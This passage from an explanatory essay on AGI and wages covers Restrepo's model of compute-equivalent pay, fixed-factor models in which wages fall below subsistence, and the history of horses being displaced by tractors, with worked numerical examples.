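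Full substitution is the harder assumption to accept, especially for care and therapy. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch. He doubts that many patients would insist on a person if an AI system could emulate the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. On this view, a preference for people makes c high but not infinite. The experiments on art labels partly fit this, since participants marked AI art down but did not treat it as worthless. Nobody has tested whether they would still mark it down if the machine were better.

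### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if, in an economy that grows forever, either the amount of that work or the value of one more hour of it must grow without limit. His examples are feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics and national security. Work is supplementary if its amount can stay fixed as the economy grows without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and possibly the work of academic economists. Which kinds of work fall into each group depends on what people in the future want.

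The definition covers more work than the word "bottleneck" suggests. Suppose output is (√X1 + √X2)², where X1 and X2 are the amounts of two kinds of work. The economy could grow forever on X2 alone. But if X1 stays at 1 hour, the value of one more hour of it is 1 + √X2, which is 11 when X2 is 100 and 101 when X2 is 10,000. X1 is therefore bottleneck work, even though the economy can do without it. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the chapter, the economists Seth Benzell and Fradkin disagreed over the term, and Fradkin said people at the conference had wanted to rename it. Benzell said that bottleneck work complements what machines do and supplementary work substitutes for it. This is too loose, because X1 is bottleneck work even though X1 and X2 are fairly good substitutes. Work is supplementary only if its value eventually stops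 rising, however much people have of everything else.

### Why machines enter the work that people do best

In conference slides for *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo argues that comparative advantage, on which Tabarrok relied, does not guarantee people a protected line of work. In the textbook version, machines would make the bread and people the wine. Restrepo objects that machines would then make ever more bread while the amount of wine stayed fixed, and unlimited bread with hardly any wine is not worth much. Once compute is plentiful, its owners earn more by using some of it to make wine.

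Suppose an economy sells one product, a maintenance contract worth $36, which takes an hour of repairs and an hour of bookkeeping. A machine needs 10 units of compute for an hour of repairs and 2 for an hour of bookkeeping. The economy has 100 workers, who can do either job, and 1,000 units of compute.

People have a comparative advantage in repairs, because an hour of repairs saves five times as much compute as an hour of bookkeeping. If machines did only bookkeeping, they would do 500 hours of it, but workers could supply only 100 hours of repairs, so the economy would complete 100 contracts and waste 400 hours of bookkeeping. If about 667 units of compute go to repairs and 333 to bookkeeping instead, machines add about 67 hours of repairs to the workers' 100, and the economy completes about 167 contracts.

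All 100 people still do repairs, so comparative advantage still determines which job they take, but it no longer keeps machines out of that job. Restrepo points out that this agrees with standard trade theory, in which a small country (here, people) that trades with a very large one (machines) may specialize completely while the large country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

The argument applies only to bottleneck work. If people had valued each repair at the same price no matter how few they got, owners might never have found it worthwhile to use compute for repairs. The chapter's first result is therefore that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

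### The wage

Once machines do some of every kind of work, everything in the economy can be valued in units of compute. If an hour of human repairs does the same work as 10 units of compute, an economy with 100 repairers working an hour each and 1,000 units of compute is equivalent to one with no people and 2,000 units.

The general derivation takes three steps. For each kind of work, add up the compute that machines use and the compute that people's hours replace:

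E = Q + c · L

The amount of work done is then simply E / c. Second, the sum of E over all kinds of work equals total compute plus all the compute that people replace, so the economy has a single pool of resources to divide. Third, with constant returns to scale, doubling the pool doubles output, so output is the pool multiplied by a constant, A, which is the output that one more unit of compute adds. People contribute most in the job where they replace the most compute, and Restrepo calls the amount replaced there the worker's compute-equivalent. The result is

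Y = A × (Q + sum of all workers' compute-equivalents)

W = A × the worker's compute-equivalent

where Y is output and Q is now the economy's total compute.

In the example, a contract takes 12 units of compute if machines do all the work, so each unit earns $36 / 12 = $3, which is A. A repairer's compute-equivalent is 10, so the wage is 10 × $3 = $30 an hour. A firm won't pay more, because $30 of compute does the same repairs. It can't pay less for long, because a rival could hire the worker at a slightly higher wage and use the freed compute to earn $30.

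Total compute does not appear in the formula for the wage.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Wage | All wages together | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $6,000 | $30 | $3,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | $33,000 | $30 | $3,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | $3,003,000 | $30 | $3,000 | 0.1% |

A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies output by 500 and leaves the wage at $30. The added income goes to the owners of compute, so labor's share of income falls toward zero without any cut in wages.

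The real economy is far from the bottom row. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. That comes to roughly 10^26 to 10^28 for eight billion people, compared with 10^21 for all the world's computers. If these figures correctly measured compute-equivalents, computing capacity would have to grow by seven to nine more powers of ten before the human portion of the pool fell to 1 percent. The estimate of 10^21 dates from 2023, and capacity had grown by three powers of ten in the previous 16 years. At that pace, the remaining growth would take around four decades. Operations per second are a crude measure, though, and a machine might need far more or far fewer than a brain to do the same job.

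### The barber's outside option

In the town with the factories, barbers got $40 because any factory would have hired them at that wage. Under full substitution, a barber who can also do repairs can still earn $30 an hour doing them, and firms will hire as many people as want to come. But this outside option equals the cost of the compute the barber would save in the best alternative job, and it stays at $30 however many machines the economy adds. The wage that kept barbers in their shops when output was $6,000 still keeps them there when output is $3 million. Baumol's mechanism still links barbers' pay to pay elsewhere, but pay elsewhere has stopped growing.

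The barber may earn somewhat more than $30. Suppose a machine needs 15 units of compute, costing $45, to give an hour of haircuts that customers like as much as the barber's. If haircuts are supplementary work, customers might value the last hour at only $35. No owner will spend $45 on compute to provide it, so only barbers cut hair, and they earn $35. If a fashion for elaborate hair pushed the price to $45, owners would start using machines to cut hair, and barbers' pay would rise no further. If demand fell instead, barbers would leave for repair work until those who remained earned $30.

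Restrepo shows that the upper limit holds for all supplementary work that only people do. If anyone doing this work earned more than their compute-equivalent, owners would have a reason to use machines instead, so the absence of machines is evidence that pay is below the cap. Pay can be far below it for people who have no other work available. If the barbers could only cut hair and there were too many of them, the last hour of haircutting might be worth $12, and they would earn $12 an hour.

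Haircuts would also stop getting more expensive relative to other things, since machine haircuts would cap their price.

Lichtenberg (2026) took an encouraging message from this part of the model. His Fortune article, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reported that the chapter argues most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is supplementary, with compute going to fusion energy or defense against asteroids instead. In his slides, workers who do supplementary work have stable employment, but their wages don't grow.

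### What more efficient machines do to pay

In the example, the wage is $36 times the ratio of the compute cost of the work people do to the compute cost of a whole contract. More compute doesn't change this ratio, so it doesn't change the wage, but better algorithms may change both.

| Compute for an hour of repairs | Compute for an hour of bookkeeping | A | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | $3.00 | $30.00 |
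| 5 | 1 | $6.00 | $30.00 |
| 10 | 1 | $3.27 | $32.73 |
| 5 | 2 | $5.14 | $25.71 |
| 2 | 2 | $9.00 | $18.00 |

If the compute needed for both bookkeeping and repairs halves, each unit of compute earns twice as much, but each worker replaces half as many units, so pay stays the same. If only bookkeeping needs less compute, pay rises, because contracts take less compute while repairs take machines as much as before. If only repairs need less compute, pay falls.

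Trammell found the same pattern in a model where owners divide capital between robots, which do what workers do, and equipment, which robots and workers both use. Improvements that make all capital more productive leave wages unchanged. He compares the arrival of robots to population growth. When the number of people and the amount of equipment both double, each person earns what they did before. But wages fall when robots become cheaper relative to equipment. If capital has an exponent of one third in his production function, a common choice, an eightfold drop in that relative price halves the wage.

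A forecast that the wage will level off therefore depends on how progress is distributed across jobs. AI developers have some reason to aim at the work that people do best, since replacing a worker there saves the most money. If they did, wages would drift down from $30 toward the bottom row of the table. Wages would not go below $18 in this example, because once machines did repairs more cheaply than bookkeeping, people would switch to bookkeeping.

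### The no-AGI zone

These workers would also earn $18 each in an economy without machines. Fifty would do repairs and fifty would keep books, and together they would complete 50 contracts worth $1,800 in total. Restrepo proves that in his model total wages can never fall below what they would be without machines.

The proof imagines a small group with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, who move to a zone where people work exactly as they did before AGI. Because of constant returns, each of them produces as much there as the average worker did in the old economy, W_old. The rest of the economy loses what they were adding, which in a competitive market is the current average wage, W_now. A competitive economy already arranges its resources to produce as much as possible, so no move of this kind can raise total output. The gain cannot exceed the loss, and so

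W_now ≥ W_old

In the example, ten workers in the zone would complete five contracts worth $180 in total, while the main economy would lose ten hours of repairs worth $300. If the wage had been $15 an hour, the loss would have been only $150, and setting up the zone would have increased output. Someone would already have done so for profit, bidding up the wage.

The result concerns the total, so many individuals can still lose, as when a translator's income falls while a plumber's rises. Fradkin called the argument ridiculous, taking it to mean that people could walk away from the machine economy and be left in peace. But the proof only compares two ways of using the same resources and doesn't depend on anyone actually leaving.

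Benzell's more serious objection is that people in the zone might have nothing to work with, since machines might use up the resources first and investors might stop building tools for people. Restrepo himself says his argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. In his model, a person's hour produces an hour of work without any tools.

Trammell gives an example in which tools matter. Capital can produce g units of output per unit on its own, or it can be used with labor to produce √(capital × labor). Owners put it wherever it earns more. When g is 1, they leave a quarter of a unit of capital with each worker, and the wage is 0.25. When g doubles to 2, they leave only a sixteenth of a unit, and the wage falls to 0.125. Each further doubling of g halves the wage again, so it approaches zero even though the economy has constant returns and labor is the only input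 in fixed supply. A worker who moved to the no-AGI zone without capital would produce nothing. Workers who owned their tools could always keep working as before, or rent the tools out and earn more.

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, had already proved a more general result. With constant returns, competitive markets and a constant interest rate, better technology raises the average wage, provided that machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In the simplest version, the change in total wages equals the extra output that the technology makes possible, minus the amount of capital times any rise in its return. If the return stays constant, workers receive the whole gain. In Trammell's example the return is g itself, so every improvement raises it and owners of capital receive more than the whole gain.

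Tabarrok's investors kept the return constant by building more machines, each of which needed an operator. But machines that work alone can multiply without pushing their own return down. Consistent with this, Restrepo's earlier paper with Moll and Rachel, *Uneven Growth* (2022), found that automation can raise returns to wealth and leave wages stagnant.

The wage floor is much less secure than the wage cap. The cap requires only that owners prefer to pay less for the same work, but the floor also requires that workers can get tools on the old terms. Benzell still put the chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today at 70 percent, and Fradkin put it at 80 percent. Reading the chapter hardly changed either estimate.

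### The baseline, tastes and constant returns

The conference also commissioned a formal response, *Discussion*, in which Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) commend the model but raise questions about its definition of AGI, its production function, its conclusion that workers gain, and its treatment of compute growth.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that the wage floor is reassuring, because it compares full substitution with an economy that has no automation. People already work alongside many machines. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson showing that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert part of a job, and they consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from partial automation to full substitution.

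The maintenance example supports them. Suppose machines can keep books but cannot do repairs. All 100 people do repairs, the economy completes 100 contracts, and the bookkeeping uses 200 of the 1,000 units of compute. The other 800 units have no use, so compute earns nothing and the workers collect the full $36. Then machines become able to do repairs for 10 units an hour. Output rises from $3,600 to $6,000, but the wage falls from $36 to $30, which is still more than the $18 workers would earn without machines. Restrepo himself describes such drops when he traces how pay changes on the way to full substitution.

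A version of the no-AGI zone does work from today's starting point if the people who enter it bring their share of today's compute. Their wages plus the income from that share cannot fall below what they jointly produced before. In the example, each worker who owned 10 of the 1,000 units would get $30 in wages and $30 from compute, a total of $60, up from $36 before. Workers who own no compute have no such protection. The objection doesn't change the wage formula, but it removes most of the reassurance for people whose only income is their pay.

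Tastes that change with income weaken this view less. Thompson and colleagues observe that Restrepo's single production function covers both how the economy makes things and how much people enjoy them, so constant returns would have to hold for enjoyment too. Evidence from Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that richer households shift their spending toward services contradicts this, as do goods that people can have enough of and goods that people buy to outdo one another.

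As long as machines do some of every kind of work, prices follow compute costs, whatever people want to buy. A worker who saves 10 units of compute an hour earns enough in that hour to buy an hour of repairs or five hours of bookkeeping, regardless of what everyone else is buying. A shift in tastes can change which work counts as bottleneck work, and it can raise pay in supplementary jobs up to the cap. It can raise pay above the cap only if people come to want something that machines cannot supply at any cost.

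Sport may be an example. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They concede that this hardly matters for growth, since an economy can expand forever once machines can do enough of the work, even if not all of it. But it matters for pay, because wages for bottleneck work that only humans can do would have no cap. Restrepo answers in his slides that athletes and artists compete with machine-made entertainment, and that the value of what they do depends on the culture. He suggests that the American football star Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia. Even an art form that everyone prized without limit would support rising wages only for a few people.

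That last point depends on who can do the work. If only stars can, they keep the gains, but if ordinary people can, employers everywhere have to match what it pays and the Baumol effect starts up again. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking what machines produce could be work of this broader kind. It argues that the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation, will limit growth, and that people will move into directing machines, verifying their work and taking on liability for it. Restrepo's assumption of full substitution excludes this, since it includes checking. The disagreement is about whether machines can check one another's work well enough, which his model isn't meant to settle.

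Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as he assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year around the turn of the century, but by only 4 percent a year in 2015–2018. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that hiring people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of the technology halved every year. Slow growth in compute would delay when pay meets the cap and make the years before then more important than the end state.

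The most serious objection is to the assumption of constant returns. Doubling every kind of work doubles output only if nothing else is scarce, and Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, which human work cannot readily replace. Caselli and Manning had already noted that if robots required some rare earth, the benefits of new technology might go to whoever owned it. Restrepo accepts that his no-AGI zone would then have to compete with the machine economy for the scarce input, and that his proof fails. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of things like land and energy. He also notes that the total of wages and income from scarce inputs would still rise, though this helps workers only if they own some of those inputs.

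If machines have to share a fixed amount of something, this affects the wage formula as well as the floor. Each additional unit of compute adds less output than the one before, so A falls as machines multiply. The wage is A times the worker's compute-equivalent, so it falls at the same rate.

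## The view that wages fall below the cost of living

In Restrepo's model, each extra machine is as useful as the one before it, so wages level off instead of falling. The most pessimistic view drops this assumption. Machines need land for power stations, copper for wiring and ports for deliveries, and people need the same things. If the number of machines grows faster than the supply of these inputs, each worker, human or machine, has less to work with, and wages fall.

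### More workers on the same land

Let T be the quantity of land, energy, infrastructure and other shared inputs, and let N be the number of workers, counting people and machines together. Each machine does exactly what a person does. Output is

Y = T^0.3 · N^0.7

Doubling both T and N doubles output, but doubling N alone raises it by only about 62 percent. In a competitive market, workers and the owners of T each earn their marginal product:

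wage = 0.7 · (T/N)^0.3

rent = 0.3 · (N/T)^0.7

If N rises 100-fold while T stays fixed, output rises by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25. The wage falls by a factor of 100^0.3, or about 4, and the rent on each unit of T rises about 25-fold.

Take a town that starts with 100 people, 100 units of T and no machines, and let each unit of output be worth $50.

| Workers, human and machine (N) | Output | Hourly wage | Income of the owners of T | All human wages together |
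|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | $35.00 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| 1,000 | $25,100 | $17.54 | $7,500 | $1,754 |
| 10,000 | $125,600 | $8.79 | $37,700 | $879 |
| 1,000,000 | $3,155,000 | $2.21 | $946,000 | $221 |

People who bought machines early lose too, because a machine earns the same per hour as a worker. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives this for AI capital that substitutes perfectly for labor, so that the capital's rental rate falls with the wage. Only T earns more per unit, because it is the only input that has not become more plentiful.

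The size of the fall depends on how much T matters to production and on how easily producers can make do with less of it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study a similar economy in which the fixed factor, which they call minerals or matter, has an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The wage then falls by a little over a third. In the formula above, T always collects the same share of income, however scarce it becomes, because the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1. A lower elasticity means that extra workers are a poor replacement for land.

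| Case (N rises 100-fold, T stays fixed) | Output rises | Wage, as a share of its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of T is 0.3 | 25-fold | 25% |
| Exponent of T is 0.1 | 63-fold | 63% |
| Land is hard to replace (elasticity 0.5) | 3.3-fold | 0.1% |
| Land is easy to replace (elasticity 2) | 53-fold | 73% |

The last two rows use Y = (0.3·T^ρ + 0.7·N^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ equal to −1 and 0.5. In the last row the wage never falls below 70 percent of its starting level, however many machines are added. An exponent of 0.3 looks high if T means only natural resources, because mining is a small part of the American economy. It is more plausible for the early years, when T also includes the factories, ports and power lines that nobody can copy quickly.

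T can grow too, but because the wage depends on the ratio T/N, T must grow as fast as N to hold the wage steady. If T grows 10-fold while N grows 100-fold, the wage still halves. Better technology can offset a fall in T/N. If a factor A multiplies output, the wage becomes 0.7 · A · (T/N)^0.3, and with T fixed, A must rise about fourfold to offset a 100-fold rise in N. If the workforce doubled every three years on the same land, A would have to rise by about 7 percent a year to keep the wage constant.

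### Why the machine workforce would keep growing

If the population grew by 1 percent a year, the workforce would take more than four centuries to grow 100-fold, and higher pay would do little to speed this up. Tabarrok based his optimism about wages on this slow growth. But a high price for machine labor encourages people to build more machines. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, cites Tabarrok's essay and the comments under it as a debate in which each side relies on sound economics and ignores the other's.

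Optimists cite the history of population growth, in which extra workers may push pay down briefly, but people find new productive things for them to do, and dense cities drive growth. Pessimists cite the history of manufacturing. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive until factories expanded, and would then cost about what they do now. Byrnes asks what happens to the price of a package of chips, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do whatever an ambitious adult can do. The package should stay valuable however much of it there is, because it is labor, but it should also become cheap, because it is a manufactured product.

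Byrnes argues that new uses for machine labor keep raising demand while new factories keep raising supply, so the price at any moment depends on which grows faster. If both grow quickly, the economy grows by far more than 100 percent a year, which contradicts a third well-tested principle, that economies do not grow anywhere near that fast. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because the three principles are inconsistent, and rejects the third.

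Byrnes's post leaves the price of such machine labor open, but he guesses that an hour of it would probably cost well under $0.10 at today's prices. In that case, people who had to compete with it could not earn enough to eat. One commenter replied that labor might be worth very little compared with an enormous economy and still buy plenty of goods, as it does in Restrepo's model. In the fixed-factor model, this reply fails when N grows faster than T and technology combined.

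It also suggests that pay would take a long time to fall to $0.10. In the town, with T and technology unchanged, the wage would reach that level only after the workforce had grown about 300 million-fold. Byrnes's figure is better read as the limit toward which competition pushes pay than as a wage to expect soon after such machines appear. But pay would be too low to live on long before then.

### Where the fall stops

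Owners stop adding machines when a new machine no longer earns back its cost. In Korinek and Suh's model this determines the long-run wage. Investors want a yearly return for waiting, ρ, and machines wear out at a yearly rate, δ, so machines multiply until

wage = rental of a machine = ρ + δ

per unit of capital. With the values they use, 4 percent and 10 percent, a $50,000 machine that does one person's work must bring in $7,000 a year, and a person doing the same work also earns $7,000. If the price of the machine drops to $10,000, pay drops to $1,400.

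Work that only people can do also protects wages less when there is a fixed factor. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks are always left for people. Pay keeps rising if there is no fixed factor, as the optimists expect, but with one it peaks after about 10 years, and after about 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines. The return on new machines falls until investors stop adding them, but automation continues.

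When people do all the work, pay cannot stay below the subsistence wage. Matthew Barnett explains in a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI that if it did, workers would starve, the workforce would shrink and pay would recover. Wages stayed near subsistence for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution because land was scarce and technology improved too slowly to keep ahead of population. But if machines make up most of the workforce, losing human workers hardly makes labor scarcer, so pay doesn't recover.

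What matters then is how much a machine needs to keep going compared with a person. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats the two symmetrically, giving each an output and an upkeep. If machines multiply until each earns only its own upkeep, it follows that

long-run wage = upkeep of a machine × (output per person / output per machine)

People can live on their wages only if they produce at least as much per unit of upkeep as machines do. If a machine could do a person's work with a fifth of the resources, the person's wage would fall to a fifth of what they need to live. Barnett expects people to produce less per unit of upkeep than machines, even machines whose hardware is no more efficient than a brain, because people tire, lose concentration and forget things.

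Korinek concludes that as machines keep improving, the human population and the marginal product of human work both fall toward zero, unless one of three conditions holds. People might keep ownership of everything, including the machines, and live on the rents. The scarce inputs to human consumption might be useless to machines. Or machines might depend on something only people can make. Full substitution rules out the third condition, and the second seems unlikely because food and housing use land or energy that machines could also use, so ownership is the exception most likely to matter. Korinek also rejects the common idea that an economy needs people as customers, because his model has a well-functioning economy in which machines produce only for machines.

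### What an hour's pay buys

The wage in the town is a quantity of output in general, but people live on food, housing and heating, which take land and energy. Measured in units of T, an hour's pay buys

wage / rent = (7/3) · (T/N)

A 100-fold rise in N therefore cuts the amount of land an hour's pay can rent by a factor of 100, not 4. Technology drops out of this formula because a higher A raises the wage and the rent in the same proportion.

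Suppose that, for each hour worked, a person needs 0.02 units of T for food and housing and $6.20 of other goods. At the start T rents for $15 a unit, so living costs are $6.50, compared with a wage of $35. As the workforce grows, the wage falls and the rent on T rises, until the wage and the cost of living meet at roughly $10.80, when the workforce has grown about 50-fold. If the rent had stayed at $15, the wage would not have fallen to the cost of living until the workforce had grown about 270-fold.

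Better technology alone does not keep wages above the cost of living. If A rises fourfold while N rises 100-fold, pay returns to $35 an hour, its level before the machines came. But the rent on a unit of T is then $1,500, so living costs are $36.20, slightly more than workers earn.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. Wages could fall quickly if machine workers are easier to add than the things they work with, such as railroads. Compute routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge job. But Barnett calls this version of the argument imprecise, because machines would also build infrastructure and do research.

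His main argument therefore concerns the long run, when everything that people or machines can build has had time to grow. He imagines copying the whole Earth, including its workers, tools and land. Output would double and wages would stay the same. If everything except the land doubled, output would less than double, and wages would fall.

Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. After the Industrial Revolution, innovation outpaced population growth and wages rose for two centuries, and machines that do research might repeat this faster. Laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management and government would also support wages. He still expects wages to fall eventually because innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about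 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

This reason is sound, but it concerns a much longer period than the forecast. Growth of 1 percent a year for a century multiplies productivity by only 2.7, which is nowhere near a physical limit. The forecast for 2125 therefore also requires either that machine research uses up most of the possible improvements within decades or that machines multiply fast enough to outpace the improvements while they continue. Either could happen, but Barnett describes his probabilities as guesses and does not derive them from the model.

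The essay is about wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic that people could still live comfortably on investments, public benefits and charity. He thinks, however, that people who lost their wealth through expropriation or revolution would be unable to earn a living.

### Why the no-AGI zone and comparative advantage give no protection

Restrepo's proof that total wages cannot fall compares two uses of the same people, in the main economy and in a zone where they work as they did before AGI. In the town before the machines, each person worked with one unit of land (T) and made $50 of output. A person who entered the zone without land would make nothing, so to make $50 again they would have to bring a unit with them. With 10,000 workers in the main economy, that unit now adds about $377 there and the person adds $8.79. Moving both into the zone would give up about $386 of output to make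 $50, so nobody would profit from setting up the zone, and nothing pushes the wage back toward $35.

Restrepo notes that the total of wages and returns to scarce inputs would still rise. In the town, it rises from $50 to $386 per person, but almost all of the $386 is rent.

Barnett and the commenters on Tabarrok's essay point out that comparative advantage does not guarantee enough pay to buy food. In the textbook examples, each country has its own land, so a country offered bad terms can go back to feeding itself. A worker who owns no land lacks this outside option and would produce nothing working alone, so any wage, including $2.21 an hour, counts as a gain from trade.

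### When more land, energy and ideas would hold wages up

Restrepo expects AGI to bring growth in land and energy. Without better technology, that growth would hold wages steady only if the shared inputs grew as fast as the machine workforce. Some inputs could grow that fast for a while. Korinek and Suh count factories, power plants, robots and computers as inputs that people can reproduce, along with chipmaking equipment, which they expect to be a bottleneck in the short term. They count land, space, minerals and solar radiation as fixed. Sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 8,000 times the power that people now use, but if energy use doubled every three years, it would reach that limit in about 40 years.

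Technology can keep wages up if it improves fast enough. When Korinek and Suh leave out the fixed factor and let machines do research as well as production, wages rise without limit. But they think fixed factors would eventually constrain both output and research, and they leave it to others to model the two effects together. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* adds that a larger economy allows more specialization, which might offset some of the drag from land. If specialization offset all of the drag, doubling the number of workers and machines would at least double output, and the returns-to-scale argument for falling wages would fail.

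The scarce input need not be physical. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025), it is the stock of problems ready for someone to work on. Each solved problem is worth 1, and an AI system solves a fraction z of the problems it attempts, say 0.8. As long as there are more problems than compute can handle, compute earns 0.8 per problem and problems are free. People have work because their time saves compute. If compute outgrows the supply of problems and AI can work without a person, some compute stands idle and its price falls to zero. Each problem then costs 0.8, paid to its owner, and everyone who solves a smaller fraction of problems than the AI loses their job.

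Garicano's proposed solution is for entrepreneurs to create more problems for AI to solve. Turning a messy need into a task that an AI system can start on takes data, checking and someone to accept liability. If this costs 0.3 per task, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until all the compute is in use, and compute earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If it costs 0.8 or more, they stop, and the owners of the existing problems collect everything. Garicano also finds that if every task still needs a person at some stage, labor receives all the income however cheap compute gets. He cites radiologists, whose pay is at a record high even though software beat them on some benchmarks by 2017.

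His condition, that creating a task must cost less than AI can earn from it, is clear and in principle measurable. But he treats the cost of creating a task as constant. If each new task took some land or energy, that cost would rise with rents. The price of compute would then fall toward zero, and so would the pay of people whose work saves compute. Even a positive price for compute does not guarantee a living wage.

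### When cheaper goods would help

Machines would make many things cheaper, and a lower wage can still buy more if prices fall by more than the wage does. Investment goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods, which is one of the conditions under which Caselli and Manning find that new technology raises average wages. But the town does not meet their other conditions, because the return on T rises 25-fold and the owners of T take more than the whole gain. The drop in pay from $35.00 to $8.79 is already measured in goods, so falling money prices do not offset it.

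Cheaper goods keep wages above the cost of living only if necessities take much less land and energy than they do now. With 10,000 workers in the town and no other improvement, someone earning $8.79 could get by if better farming and building methods cut the land needed for food and housing by about two thirds, from 0.02 units to just under 0.007. When N has risen 1,000-fold, the wage is $4.41, which would not cover the $6.20 of other goods even if food and housing took no land, so those goods would have to get cheaper too.

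### When owning the scarce inputs would help

People who own T gain rent even as their wages fall. If each of the 100 people in the town owned one unit, their income would rise from $50 an hour to $386 when the workforce grew 100-fold, not counting any income from machines. Someone who owned about 0.07 units, or 7 percent of an equal share, would gain as much in rent as they lost in pay. Someone who owned only the 0.02 units that feed and house them would not have to pay the higher rent, and would earn $8.79, more than the $6.20 they would need for everything else.

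This works only for people who own T before its price rises and who manage to keep it. By the time wages have fallen to a quarter, rent on a unit of T is 25 times as high, so people who try to buy in afterward would have to do so out of their reduced wages. Owners who sell to cover a few bad years would lose their protection just as it became most valuable. Unless a government taxes the rents and shares them out, the gains go to whoever already owns the land, minerals and energy, and a tenant with no savings would have only the $8.79.

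## What happened to horses and other draft animals

Horses and mules are the only large class of workers that already has a general substitute. A horse earns no wage, but the comparison with people is fairly direct. The value of its work corresponds to pay and the cost of keeping it to the subsistence wage, and its owner decides whether the work is worth the cost. For about 150 years, new transport technology left horses with as much work as before or more. Then, within about half a century, engines took over nearly all of it.

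### How canals and railways kept horses in work

England began building canals on a large scale around 1750. A horse towing a barge can move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, so some observers expected canals to put many transport horses out of work. But cheaper transport brought much more freight, and the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* finds that total demand for horses held steady or grew. It is unclear whether canal routes employed more horses than before, since freight along them would have had to grow about 50-fold to keep even the same number at work.

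Railways competed with horses more directly. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 only one did. But horses still had to carry passengers and goods to and from the stations, and trains brought so many of both that this local work grew by more than the horses' long-distance work shrank. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. England's total horse population grew throughout the century, though more slowly than its human population. In the United States, even the number of horses per person was still rising in 1900.

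In 1900, someone defending the horse's prospects could have pointed to 150 years of failed predictions that machines would replace it. The steady labor share that Tabarrok cites for people is limited evidence for the same reason: it also comes from a period when machines could replace only some of the work.

### How many animals there were

Counts of American horses differ because they cover different animals. The economic historian William White counts more than 24 million horses and mules on farms in 1910, or three to four per farm. Others worked in cities and mines, and their numbers fell first. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) compiled a longer series in *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of how tractors spread across American farms.

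| What the count covers | Early figure | Later figure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses off farms | 3.45 million (1910) | 0.38 million (1925) | 89% |
| Horses and mules of all ages on farms | 26.7 million (1918) | about 3 million (1960) | 89% |
| Work animals aged three and over on farms | 20.7 million (1923) | at most 3 million (1960) | at least 85% |

The often-quoted fall of 85 percent by 1960 is probably measured from a count of horses alone or of adult animals. The national total hardly changed between 1910 and 1920, because farms added animals while cities lost them. The number of adult work animals peaked five years after the farm total, because the last large generations of colts were still growing up after farmers cut back on breeding.

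Mules in the American South lasted longest. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, the share of farms with mules rose from 49 percent in 1900 to 58 percent in 1935. Animals there supplied about as much pulling power in 1940 as in 1910, while on the northern plains animal power fell by 40 percent. White dates the tractor's arrival in the South to 1934, when International Harvester began selling a model small enough to replace a farmer's only mule. The share of farms in those four states with a tractor rose from under 4 percent in 1940 to 47 percent in 1959, and animal power fell by two thirds over roughly the same period. White notes that farmers in other parts of the world still use draft animals extensively.

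### The decades when horses and tractors shared farms

Early tractors plowed well but were too heavy and too low to cultivate growing corn or cotton. The Farmall, a general-purpose tractor that appeared in the mid-1920s, could do both. Rubber tires, available from 1932, let tractors haul loads along roads. Farmers with tractors still needed horses until machines could do all of these jobs.

Olmstead and Rhode's figures for 1940 to 1954 show the overlap.

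| Percentage of American farms with | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules but no tractor | 53.0 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Both | 18.6 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| A tractor but no horses or mules | 4.5 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
| Neither | 23.9 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

In 1940, four out of five farms that owned a tractor still kept draft animals, but tractors already supplied 65 percent of the pulling power on farms, up from 11 percent in 1920. Head counts therefore understate how far tractors had replaced animals. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for anything. Some farmers kept old animals out of attachment. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 19,000 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

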